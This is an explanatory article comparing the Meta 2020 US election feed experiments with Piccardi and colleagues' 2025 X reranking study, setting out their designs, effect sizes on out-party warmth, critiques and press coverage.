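# Tiziano Piccardi's 2025 feed experiment on X and the Meta 2020 election studies: how the two sets of results compare

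## What the Meta 2020 election experiments found, and how the findings were disputed

Most social media platforms use algorithms that predict which posts a person will click on, comment on or share, and place those near the top of the feed. Many people suspect that this ranking deepens political hostility, since divisive posts tend to get a lot of clicks and comments.

Two sets of experiments in the United States have tested whether altering people's real social media feeds affects their political attitudes, and at first sight the results disagree. In 2023, a team of academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that large changes to people's feeds during the 2020 presidential election barely changed their political attitudes. In November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that moving hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X changed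 how warmly those people felt toward the other party.

This hostility is called affective polarization, which means dislike of the opposing party and its supporters, not disagreement over policy. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. Each point is called a degree, and a person's rating of the opposing party's supporters is called their out-party warmth. To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers convert them to standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ on a scale to begin with. For instance, if thermometer ratings had an SD of 20 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD would be 2 degrees.

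A null result means that an experiment detected no effect. It rules out effects above a certain size, but because every experiment has a margin of error, a smaller effect could still exist. The result also applies only to the change the researchers made and the length of time they kept it in place.

Reranking changes the order of posts in a feed by moving them lower (downranking) or higher (upranking). The 2020 experiments made broad feed changes, which altered the ordering rule or the handling of a whole class of sources or posts, regardless of the posts' content. Piccardi's team used targeted reranking, which moves only posts with a defined type of content, such as hostility to the other party.

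### Three changes to the feed

The Meta project recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of users' feeds. Prithvi Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that 193,880 adults agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw an invitation. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to an ordinary feed or an altered one for three months from late September 2020, and surveyed them before and after the election.

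Andrew Guess of Princeton led the first experiment with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, and published it in *Science*. They switched some people on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), puts the number of volunteers at about 40,000. People on the chronological feed used the platforms less. According to the project's press release, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, volunteers with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time a day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed only 37% more. That works out to about a fifth less time. (The news report's figure of half may come from setting 37 against 73.)

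The chronological feed also had mixed effects on what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, though from a base of only 2.6% of the feed. Posts from moderate friends also became more common, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Affective polarization, issue polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

The same three researchers led the second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), also in *Science*. A reshare is a post that someone passes on from another account, which is how posts usually go viral. For three months, a random set of Facebook volunteers saw no reshares. Their time on the platform fell slightly, from 73% above the average user's to 64% above. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%,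 but removing reshares again had no significant effect on polarization.

These volunteers did know less about recent news afterward. Guess gave the likely reason in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Grossmann (2023). Most of the political news people see on Facebook arrives as reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so removing reshares removes more good information than bad.

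The third experiment, reported in *Nature* by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined the idea of the echo chamber with 23,377 Facebook users. A Facebook classifier estimated the political leaning of each user and of the user's friends, Pages and groups. For the treated group, the team downranked all posts from sources on the user's own side, including non-political posts. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the comparison group, a cut of about a third. The treated group had 92 views a day from these sources, compared with 143 for the comparison group.

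Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, whose share rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. The share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Uncivil posts, which the team was not trying to reduce, fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, and when people saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than before to react to it.

Nyhan and colleagues named eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They found no detectable effect on any of them and could rule out effects of ±0.12 SD or more on all eight, which is 2.4 degrees on the imaginary thermometer above. Seven of the eight estimates were within ±0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD toward more partisan answers and was less precise. The test was sensitive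 for affective polarization, where the smallest effect the team could expect to detect within its sample was 0.019 SD. The researchers also checked 272 subgroup estimates and found no significant effects.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect of each of the three experiments on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations.

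Later papers from the project had similar results. For one, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Iyer reports that affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD in the Facebook group and 0.030 SD in the Instagram group, and that neither change was significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political ads for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of more than 60,000 users also had no detectable effect on polarization. If six weeks without Facebook moves affective polarization by about 0.03 SD, reordering Facebook posts over a similar period was unlikely to move it much more.

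### The authors' explanations

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, said in the University of Texas at Austin release, "What we don't know is why." Nyhan and colleagues offered several possibilities. Politics is a small part of Facebook. For the median user, posts about politics made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. Facebook is also a small part of what most people read, watch and hear. Persuasion is always difficult, and probably more so during a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the team had only reduced like-minded content, and adding more might still increase polarization even though reducing it did not lower polarization.

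Subgroup results from Nyhan and colleagues weaken the explanation that the experiment failed because most people see so little politics. If that were the reason, the effect should have been larger among people who had been seeing a lot of politics, and the researchers found no sign of that. Subgroup estimates are less precise than the overall estimate, so these results don't rule the explanation out.

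Guess told Grossmann that three months was longer than any experiment he had worked on, but that some volunteers had been on these platforms for more than a decade. Three months with a different feed might not undo whatever years of use had done to their attitudes, and could not reveal it. Nyhan and colleagues also accept this limit, although they found no difference in results by how long people had been on Facebook. The volunteers' friends also kept their ordinary feeds, so the posts those friends shared still reflected the algorithm's choices.

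Guess also said of the chronological feed that "there's a lot of different changes happening simultaneously" and that the net effect was difficult to predict. Fewer uncivil posts might have made people warmer toward the other party, while more political posts and more untrustworthy ones made them colder. This matters for any comparison with targeted reranking, because a null result from a broad change could mean either that none of its parts had an effect or that their effects canceled out.

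### The terms with Meta

Because Meta had an obvious interest in the answer, the terms of the collaboration drew nearly as much attention as the findings. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and the University of Texas at Austin release states that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds. The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their analysis plans before the data were available, and Meta had no power to block publication. Meta paid the costs of the research, but the academics took no money from it. One consequence was that they never held the raw data on individual users, which Meta normally opens only to people on its payroll. Meta employees ran the analyses on that data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains. (CITAP is a research center at the University of North Carolina, and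 one of its researchers was on the project team.)

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's rapporteur, or outside observer. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 people. In his report for *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other researchers should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He gave the details in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

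Some of the academics had wanted to design new kinds of feed and test whether these reduced polarization, but Meta was not willing. The academics could turn off or reduce existing Facebook features, not add new ones. This limit is tighter than the press release suggests, and it may help explain why all three experiments were broad.

Wagner also said that the order of publication followed a recommendation from Meta's researchers to finish the feed experiments first. They told him they thought these were the least likely of the planned papers to show large effects. He acknowledged that there was an innocent reason for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyze. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably would not volunteer information. He saw one episode that fit this description, involving data on who follows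 whom, but could not tell whether it was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the papers added to evidence against the idea that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers show.

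The academics defended the arrangement. Guess told Grossmann that it had "maximized the intellectual freedom" of the outside researchers. Malhotra gave a more practical defense in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023), saying that anyone who wants data from inside these companies can either collaborate or wait for the law to change. Wagner's criticisms concern which questions the team could ask and which findings were published first. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone altered a result.

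### An unusual comparison group

The chronological-feed experiment compared a newest-first feed with Facebook's standard algorithm, but a year later it emerged that the algorithm had not been standard during those months. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, intended to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report them.

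Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate the effect of the changes. They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than at other times in the year around the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase given above, but measured against the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of it. Readers of Guess and colleagues' paper could come away thinking that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the protection was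 temporary.

They are cautious about the size of the effect. The period they studied only partly overlaps with the experiment. They rated outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated misinformation reports, and a surge of false stories after the election may have distorted the estimate. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is not public. But the Meta project's own researchers supported their argument in a December 2024 paper, which Iyer summarizes. These researchers found that views of the most widely shared misinformation dropped to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election, and they credited the break-glass measures.

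As Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, the 2023 paper had already included a warning that the results might have differed with another ranking system in the comparison. Malhotra had also told Savchuk that the findings apply only to the algorithms of fall 2020. The editors of *Science* responded to the criticism with an editorial, "Context matters in social media". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, they wrote that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions.

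The critique by Bagchi and colleagues only partly weakens the finding on polarization. They measured what people saw and have no data on attitudes. Participants were also randomly assigned to their feeds, so the null result is still valid as a comparison between a chronological feed and the Facebook feed of late 2020. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a chronological feed replaced the algorithm in an ordinary month, when the algorithm might be letting through more inflammatory material.

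### Effects beyond the individual user

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, did not dispute the technical work. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, he cited the finding that the algorithm shows people less politics than a chronological feed does as evidence against the popular theory that Facebook pushes politics on its users. But he objected that the experiments looked for effects in the wrong place. In his view, social media most strongly affects the people who produce posts, because they see how many likes and shares each post gets and adjust. Changing the feeds of some thousands of readers leaves those incentives in place, and the volunteers still read posts written for the algorithm everyone else still has.

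Two other critics applied the argument to hostility. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder (2023) argue that ranking by engagement rewards politicians and publishers for divisive material, and that this may be the largest effect. Their claim is hard to test directly because no one can randomly assign whole communities to live without social media for years. Guess largely agreed that the studies had left a gap. He told Grossmann that they had not looked at the behavior of political leaders, and said it deserves more attention.

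Munger also objected that the experiments could not study the platforms' history, and that the results were 32 months old when they appeared, by which time TikTok had changed how social media works. Cunningham tried to estimate how much of social media's long-term effect such short experiments miss. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. The experiments, as he describes them, cut one person's exposure to political content by 15% for a month and a half, roughly the time between the first changes to the feeds and the first survey after the election. Allowing for duration, for friends and family, and for the platforms people used besides Facebook, he guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, about half of the growth, but he considers the results consistent with social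 media having caused all of it. He doubts that it did, because polarization was rising for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

Iyer and Schroeder point out that short-term changes seldom shift settled attitudes of any kind, and they recommend asking people about particular posts as well. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports on a study that did this with tweets. People felt worse about the other side after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets in chronological order. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such reactions last. Guess and colleagues had asked about general attitudes, from two weeks to three months after the feeds changed. Both findings can be right, because a post can irritate someone immediately but have little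 effect on their survey answers weeks later.

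## Piccardi's experiment on X, and why its authors expected a different result

The Meta project could test only changes that Meta agreed to make. Tiziano Piccardi, then at Stanford University, and five colleagues found a way to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. They published the results in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). A year earlier they had posted a preprint, a draft released before journal publication, titled *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The two versions agree on the sample, design and main findings.

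### How the extension reordered feeds

The team used a browser extension, a small program that people add to Chrome or Edge. X's default feed, "For You", arrives in batches of about 35 posts, including five ads. Each time a participant loaded a batch, the extension intercepted it before it appeared on the screen and sent it to the team's server.

The team used a small language model to identify political posts, defined broadly to include posts about politicians, activists, social issues, news and current events. They checked it against 300 posts that people had labeled. About 92% of the posts it marked as political were political, and it found about 90% of the political posts in the set. The team then used a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to classify each political post with eight yes-or-no questions, one for each factor in the AAPA category (antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity).

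The factors come from an earlier experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, which tested 25 ways of reducing such attitudes. Three concern democratic rules: support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates, and violence against the other party's supporters. Four concern hostility and distrust: dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to have contact with them, distrust of people in general, and skepticism of facts that favor the other side. The eighth is opposition to cooperation between the parties.

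A post counted as AAPA (antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity) if it expressed at least four of the eight factors, so a post could qualify on hostility and distrust alone, with nothing antidemocratic in it. The most common factors in participants' feeds were unwillingness to have contact with the other side, skepticism of its facts, and dislike of it.

The server then reordered the batch and sent it back. The process added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. For people assigned to see less AAPA, the server moved each AAPA post down by its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of five moved down 150 places. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so most would not have reached it. The team deleted nothing, so anyone who kept scrolling would eventually see the post. Chenyan Jia, one of the authors, told Northeastern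 University that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

Adding AAPA was harder because the team could not search all of X for hostile posts. The server used posts that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. It chose one at random from the 100 with the highest scores and inserted it at a random place in the feed, about once every 30 posts. The added posts were therefore mostly attacks on the other side by the participant's own, whereas downranking applied to hostile posts from either side.

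### Who took part and what the team measured

Between 7 July and 14 August 2024, the team recruited US adults from two online survey panels. All of them used X and identified as Democrats or Republicans. A screening program scrolled through each person's feed, and the team invited only the 73% whose feeds were at least 5% political. Of the 1,662 people who qualified and completed the first survey, 1,256 finished the study. About two-thirds of them were Democrats.

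The team ran two experiments in parallel. 
The one that reduced AAPA had 727 participants who finished, and the one that increased it had 529. In each, the team randomly assigned participants to a reordered feed or to a control group that kept X's own order. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days, which provided a baseline. The treated groups then had reordered feeds for seven days. The control groups also used the extension, with the same delay, and took the same surveys.

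Participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer before the experiment and again the day after it ended. During the experiment, the extension also placed occasional surveys in the feed. These looked like posts on a yellow background, with a slider for rating either the other party or an emotion at that moment. On average, participants answered about 13 questions about the other party over the ten days.

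### What changed

In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that after a week with less AAPA, warmth toward the opposing party was 2.11 degrees higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. After a week with more AAPA, warmth was 2.48 degrees lower (interval 0.17 to 4.79). In *Science*, they describe both shifts as more than 2 degrees and report no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

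Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be negligible or more than 4 degrees. The team had used a pilot with 70 people to plan an experiment with a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but the final margins of error imply a chance closer to one half. Experiments this imprecise tend to overestimate the size of any significant effect they find. But the team had registered its predictions in advance, and two separate groups moved in the predicted directions.

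The surveys in the feed gave similar results. Warmth rose by 3.24 degrees with less AAPA (interval 1.21 to 5.27) and fell by 2.56 degrees with more (0.59 to 4.53). These ratings partly reflect people's immediate reactions. In the experiment that reduced AAPA, people in the control group saw the survey soon after a hostile post, while people in the treatment group saw it without that post. The survey on the day after the experiment is a better test of whether a change in attitude lasts, though only to the next day.

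The experiment changed how much anger and sadness people reported while using X. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less AAPA reported 5.05 points less anger and 3.68 points less sadness. Those who saw more reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Ratings of calm and excitement did not change significantly. The survey after the experiment found no significant effects on any emotion, but it used a cruder measure, a five-point scale of how often people had felt each emotion over the past week.

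The team also asked participants about the other seven AAPA factors, including their own support for political violence and for undemocratic candidates. After adjusting for the number of tests, the team found no significant change in any of these attitudes. The main finding is therefore about feelings toward the other party, and there is no clear evidence that participants' commitment to democracy changed.

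### Time on X, likes and reposts

Platforms might accept a less hostile feed if people used it just as much. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in visits, time spent, likes, reposts or replies, and conclude that any effect would be small. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

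The preprint's raw figures point in the same direction. People shown less AAPA spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 for their control group, and liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96%. But people shown more AAPA also spent less time than their control group (41.3 minutes against 44.4), so the differences in time may be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a tenth of users' time, which would be important to a company that sells advertising.

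During the baseline days, participants also liked political posts containing AAPA slightly less often than other political posts (4.6% against 5.23%), although they liked political posts overall more often than nonpolitical ones (5.07% against 4.29%). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, however, reports that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people tweets with 0.24 SD more hostility toward the other side than a chronological feed did. Both results could hold if the ranking favors political posts in general, or if it uses signals other than likes.

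### Limits of the experiment

The extension worked only in desktop browsers. On one of the two panels, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others were on phones or other unsupported devices. The team told participants to use X only in the browser. If some also used the phone app, their total exposure to hostile posts changed by less than recorded.

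In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, adds that people willing to install such a program may differ from other users. In the same article, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome warns against generalizing the size of the effect, since it was measured during a heated campaign among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

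The experiment also shows nothing about attitudes more than a day after the feeds returned to normal. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, said that the effects might fade or build up over time. The authors answer that a platform that adopted the method would apply it continuously, so the effect would not have to outlast the treatment. That is reasonable, but a week's data can't show whether people would get used to a calmer feed.

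The experiment seems to have had only a minor problem with participants guessing its purpose and giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, a common worry in such studies. When asked afterward, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the proportion was almost the same in every group. The team also trained a model to predict from participants' comments whether they were in a treated or control group, and it did no better than chance.

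Munger's objection to the Meta experiments also applies here, since the results cover only the people who read hostile posts, not those who write them.

### The authors' explanation for the earlier null results

Piccardi and colleagues knew of the Meta findings when they designed their experiment, but they had a different idea of how feeds might polarize people. They thought the effect depended on whether the posts themselves were polarizing. On this view, a feed that promotes genuine political discussion should do less harm than one that promotes demagoguery, even if both contain the same amount of politics.

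Switching to a chronological feed or showing people fewer posts from their own side changes the amount of polarizing content only indirectly, and changes much else too. The authors call such changes "diffuse" and think this makes mixed results more likely. They cite two earlier field experiments that exposed people to more content from the other side, one of which reduced polarization while the other increased it. When the *Science* paper came out, Stanford University (2025) reported the researchers' view that earlier interventions had been "rather blunt instruments".

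They also had some direct evidence for their approach from an earlier laboratory study, in which several of the same researchers used the eight factors to rerank a fixed set of posts, which reduced hostility toward the other party. Until recently, nobody could have done this with live feeds, because it requires a program that can judge each post's content in the seconds before the user sees it.

### How much hostile content each experiment removed

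If the authors are right, the Meta experiments should have removed much less hostile content than theirs. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which reduced posts from like-minded sources, allows a rough comparison.

| | Nyhan and colleagues (Facebook, 2020) | Piccardi and colleagues (X, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in the feed | 6.9% (median user) | 32% (average participant) |
| Hostile posts without the change | 3.15% of views ("uncivil") | 10.6% of views (AAPA) |
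| Hostile posts with the change | 2.81% | about 0.9% |
| Fewer hostile posts viewed per day | 1.24 | about 15 |
| Length of the change | three months | seven days |

The last two figures on hostile posts in the X column are calculated from the 91.2% cut in AAPA and the average of 158 posts a day. By this count, downranking on X removed about 12 times as many hostile posts a day as the Facebook experiment did.

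The chronological feed is a less clear case. It cut uncivil posts by 43%. If those posts had made up about 3.15% of the feed to begin with, as in the other experiment, the cut amounted to about 1.4% of the feed, compared with almost 10% on X. The chronological feed also increased political and untrustworthy posts, so "diffuse" describes it well.

The comparison is rough because the classifiers were built to detect different things. Facebook's detected uncivil language, so it could flag a rude comment about football and miss a polite post saying that the other party's voters can't be trusted. AAPA could include that post but not the football comment. Facebook feeds in 2020 may therefore have contained a good deal of partisan hostility that the 3.15% figure leaves out.

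The proportion from X gives an estimate for Facebook. About a third of the political posts on X were AAPA. If the same was true of the 6.9% of Facebook posts that were political, AAPA would have made up about 2.3% of the feed, or six of the 267 posts that the comparison group viewed each day. Even a perfectly targeted change would then have removed only six posts a day, less than half as many as on X. So the cut on X was large partly because it was targeted and partly because the team chose to study feeds with much more hostility to remove. The team excluded people who saw little politics, which contributed to this difference. Among everyone it screened, politics made up 12.1% of the median feed.

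The experiments' different lengths further complicate the comparison. Downranking on X removed about 107 hostile posts from the average participant's feed over seven days, while the smaller daily cut on Facebook added up to about 113 over three months. If the total matters, the two groups had nearly the same treatment, but only one group's attitudes changed. The authors' explanation works better if attitudes depend on how much hostility people see each day, which neither experiment tested.

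Piccardi's two experiments also show that the number of posts can't be the only thing that matters. Downranking removed about 15 AAPA posts a day, while upranking increased exposure by only 23%, or about four posts a day. But the effects on warmth were similar in size. Each added post may have had a stronger effect because the added posts were among the highest-scoring. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other.

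This uncertainty changes the effect we should expect from the Facebook experiment. Suppose that warmth changes in proportion to the number of hostile posts people see each day. Seeing 1.24 fewer a day would then raise warmth by about 0.17 degrees at the rate from the downranking experiment, or about 0.8 degrees at the rate from the upranking experiment. If thermometer ratings have an SD of 20 degrees, these are effects of less than 0.01 SD and about 0.04 SD. The smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could expect to detect was 0.019 SD, so they would probably have missed the smaller effect and found the larger one.

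## How scientists and the press read the two sets of results together

*Science* published Piccardi's experiment on 27 November 2025, and other researchers began comparing it with the Meta studies the same day. They disagreed about whether it overturned the earlier null results, explained them, or was run on a platform too different from Meta's to compare.

### What other researchers made of the difference

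Science Media Centre Spain, which gathers expert comments for journalists, introduced the paper by saying that its conclusions "contradict previous research published in the same journal". It added that Meta had collaborated on and funded the earlier study. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at Oviedo, likewise wrote that the new work "directly challenges" the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. But by his description, Guess and colleagues changed the rule for ordering the feed, while Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile and antidemocratic content people saw.

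Walter Quattrociocchi, commenting on the same page, said the study "helps reconcile the mixed evidence". He thought that changing the political slant of what people see often has little effect, but changing the amount of animosity has a measurable one.

This fits the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which changed whose posts people saw but removed few uncivil ones. Other results fit less well. The chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43% with no detectable effect on polarization, although its other changes may have hidden an effect. In the two earlier field experiments that Piccardi and colleagues cite, showing people more content from the other side raised polarization in one and lowered it in the other.

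An exploratory analysis in the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues gives some support to Quattrociocchi's view. They checked which of the eight AAPA factors predicted colder feelings at the end of the study, after allowing for how people felt at the start. They name partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and skepticism of facts that favor the other side. The list leaves out support for violence and for undemocratic practices, so ordinary partisan hostility may explain most of the effect. This is only a correlation, because the team did not randomly assign people to see one factor or another.

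*Science* published Piccardi's paper with a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, *Platform-independent experiments on social media*. Tucker had co-led the Meta project, so he had a stake in the comparison. According to a summary of the commentary, they suggest that Piccardi may have found effects where the Meta team did not because he intervened on individual posts. The Meta experiments changed features of the platform or treated whole groups of sources alike.

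But they also stress that the platforms differed. X had loosened its moderation after Elon Musk bought it, which makes it hard to compare with Facebook in 2020. They warn in the opening of the commentary, posted online by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2025), that later changes to a platform can invalidate what researchers found there. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* quotes a passage in which they repeat the warning and add that a finding about Facebook may not hold for TikTok. Accepting both results is convenient for Tucker, but this reading also means that his own project's findings may be out of date.

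In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2025), Munger considers the Meta project the high point of empirical research on social media. But he argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments, so the project's precise estimates may not apply to the platforms people use now. He wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects instead of waiting for academics to do it. The same objection will eventually apply to Piccardi's estimates, although other teams can repeat his experiment more easily.

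The explanations based on content and on platform are difficult to separate because the two sets of experiments differ in both. Testing a broad feed change on X would help separate them, and one of the experiments published in 2026 did this.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the whole debate leaves out the effect of ranking on what people post. As they learn which messages ranking rewards, the supply of content gradually changes for everyone. This objection is close to Munger's earlier one about incentives, and it applies equally to both sets of experiments.

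### Testing the word "contradict"

Two experimental results contradict each other if the experiments made the same change, measured the same outcome, and produced estimates that can't both be true.

The changes were clearly different, since Nyhan and colleagues downranked everything from like-minded sources and Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts.

The two studies measured similar but not identical outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues used one thermometer rating of the other party's supporters, taken the day after the feeds returned to normal. Nyhan and colleagues used a standardized scale of affective polarization, averaged over one or two surveys in November and December 2020. Many such scales also count warmth toward a person's own party, which would dilute a change in out-party warmth. The Facebook feeds were still altered during those surveys, so the null result can't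 be due to an effect that faded once the feeds returned to normal.

Comparing the estimates requires converting degrees to SDs. The preprint gives no SD for the first thermometer ratings, but its regression tables allow an estimate. When an experiment splits people evenly into two groups, the width of the treatment effect's confidence interval divided by the width of the interval for the first rating's coefficient should be about twice that rating's SD. In the experiment that reduced AAPA, the widths are 3.91 and 0.08, which implies an SD of about 24 degrees. The same calculation gives about 21 for the other experiment. Both are approximate because the published figures are rounded, so the table below shows the results for SDs of 20 and 25.

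| Effect on out-party warmth (95% interval) | In degrees | If the SD is 20 | If the SD is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less AAPA | 2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.20) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| More AAPA | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.01) | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |

These figures come from participants who also answered at least one survey in the feed. Among all 727 people who finished the experiment that reduced exposure to AAPA content, the effect was slightly smaller, at 1.87 degrees (0.05 to 3.69), or 0.07 to 0.09 SD.

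Nyhan and colleagues only reduced exposure, so the row for less AAPA is the fairer comparison. Their estimate for affective polarization was within 0.03 SD of zero. Their bound of ±0.12 SD applies to all eight attitude measures, but for seven of them, including affective polarization, the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of ±0.1 SD or more. The best estimate from X is therefore at least about three times as large as the Facebook estimate, but it is close to the bound, and much of the X interval falls within the bound.

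That bound is probably too high, however. By the usual convention, an experiment likely to detect an effect of 0.019 SD has a margin of error of about 0.013 SD. That would limit the effect among the Facebook participants to about 0.04 SD. Only the low end of the X interval overlaps with this range. If the true effect on Facebook was exactly zero, the difference between the two results is about as well established as the X result, which only just reached statistical significance.

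So both findings could be correct, and if the effects do differ, the different changes to the feed are an obvious possible cause. The 2025 experiment contradicts a claim that some readers took from the 2023 papers, that reordering a feed can't affect how people feel about the other party. Saying it contradicts the papers' results would be too strong.

### "Three years" of polarization in a week

Most accounts of Piccardi's experiment say that a week of reranking changed feelings toward the other party by as much as three years of American history. Piccardi and his colleagues made this comparison by dividing their effect by the average yearly fall in warmth toward the other party over the long term. In the preprint, 2.11 degrees corresponds to 3 years and 2.48 degrees to 3.6 years, which implies an average fall of about 0.7 degrees a year. They describe this method as common practice and cite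 Santoro and Broockman, who studied conversations between members of the two parties.

The arithmetic is reasonable. By Cunningham's figure, affective polarization grew 1.1 SD over 40 years, or 0.0275 SD a year. At that rate, 0.08 to 0.11 SD equals about three to four years of growth. But the comparison leaves out the margin of error. At 0.7 degrees a year, the confidence interval for reduced AAPA exposure runs from about two and a half months to nearly six years.

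The same conversion makes some of the Meta results sound larger. Deactivating Facebook for six weeks reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, or about 13 months' worth, though the estimate was not statistically significant. The 0.1 SD bound from Nyhan and colleagues would convert to more than three and a half years. Effects are likely to impress readers more in years than in SDs, so a fair comparison has to use the same unit for both sets of experiments.

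The comparison also concerns only the size of the change. The historical decline lasted and occurred across the population, while the experiment found a difference between two groups of volunteers one day after a week of treatment. Nobody knows how large that difference was a month later.

Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, argues that shifts of about two degrees would become substantial when applied to millions of people over months or years. They might if they last or build up, but an extra 2.11 degrees every week would exceed the 100-degree scale in less than a year. Any buildup must therefore level off, and the experiment was too short to show where. According to the summary of their commentary, Allen and Tucker also leave open what a two-point shift means in practice.

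### Headlines before and after Piccardi's experiment

Many headlines in July 2023 said that changing Facebook's algorithm would not help. The Los Angeles Times ran an Associated Press report, *Deep dive into Meta's algorithms* (2023), under a headline saying that polarization "has no easy fix". Fortune ran the same report, Klepper (2023), *'It's not simple'*, under a headline saying that researchers had tried to fix America's polarization, which ended with "They failed". The researchers had the more modest goal of testing what changes to a feed do.

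Headlines varied widely, as a list of coverage in Straight Arrow News' *New research suggests social media doesn’t fuel political polarization* shows. Politico wrote that Facebook "doesn't make people more partisan", which three months of altered feeds could not establish. The Verge was closer to the evidence when it wrote that chronological feeds would not fix polarization, and its headline mentioned Meta's backing.

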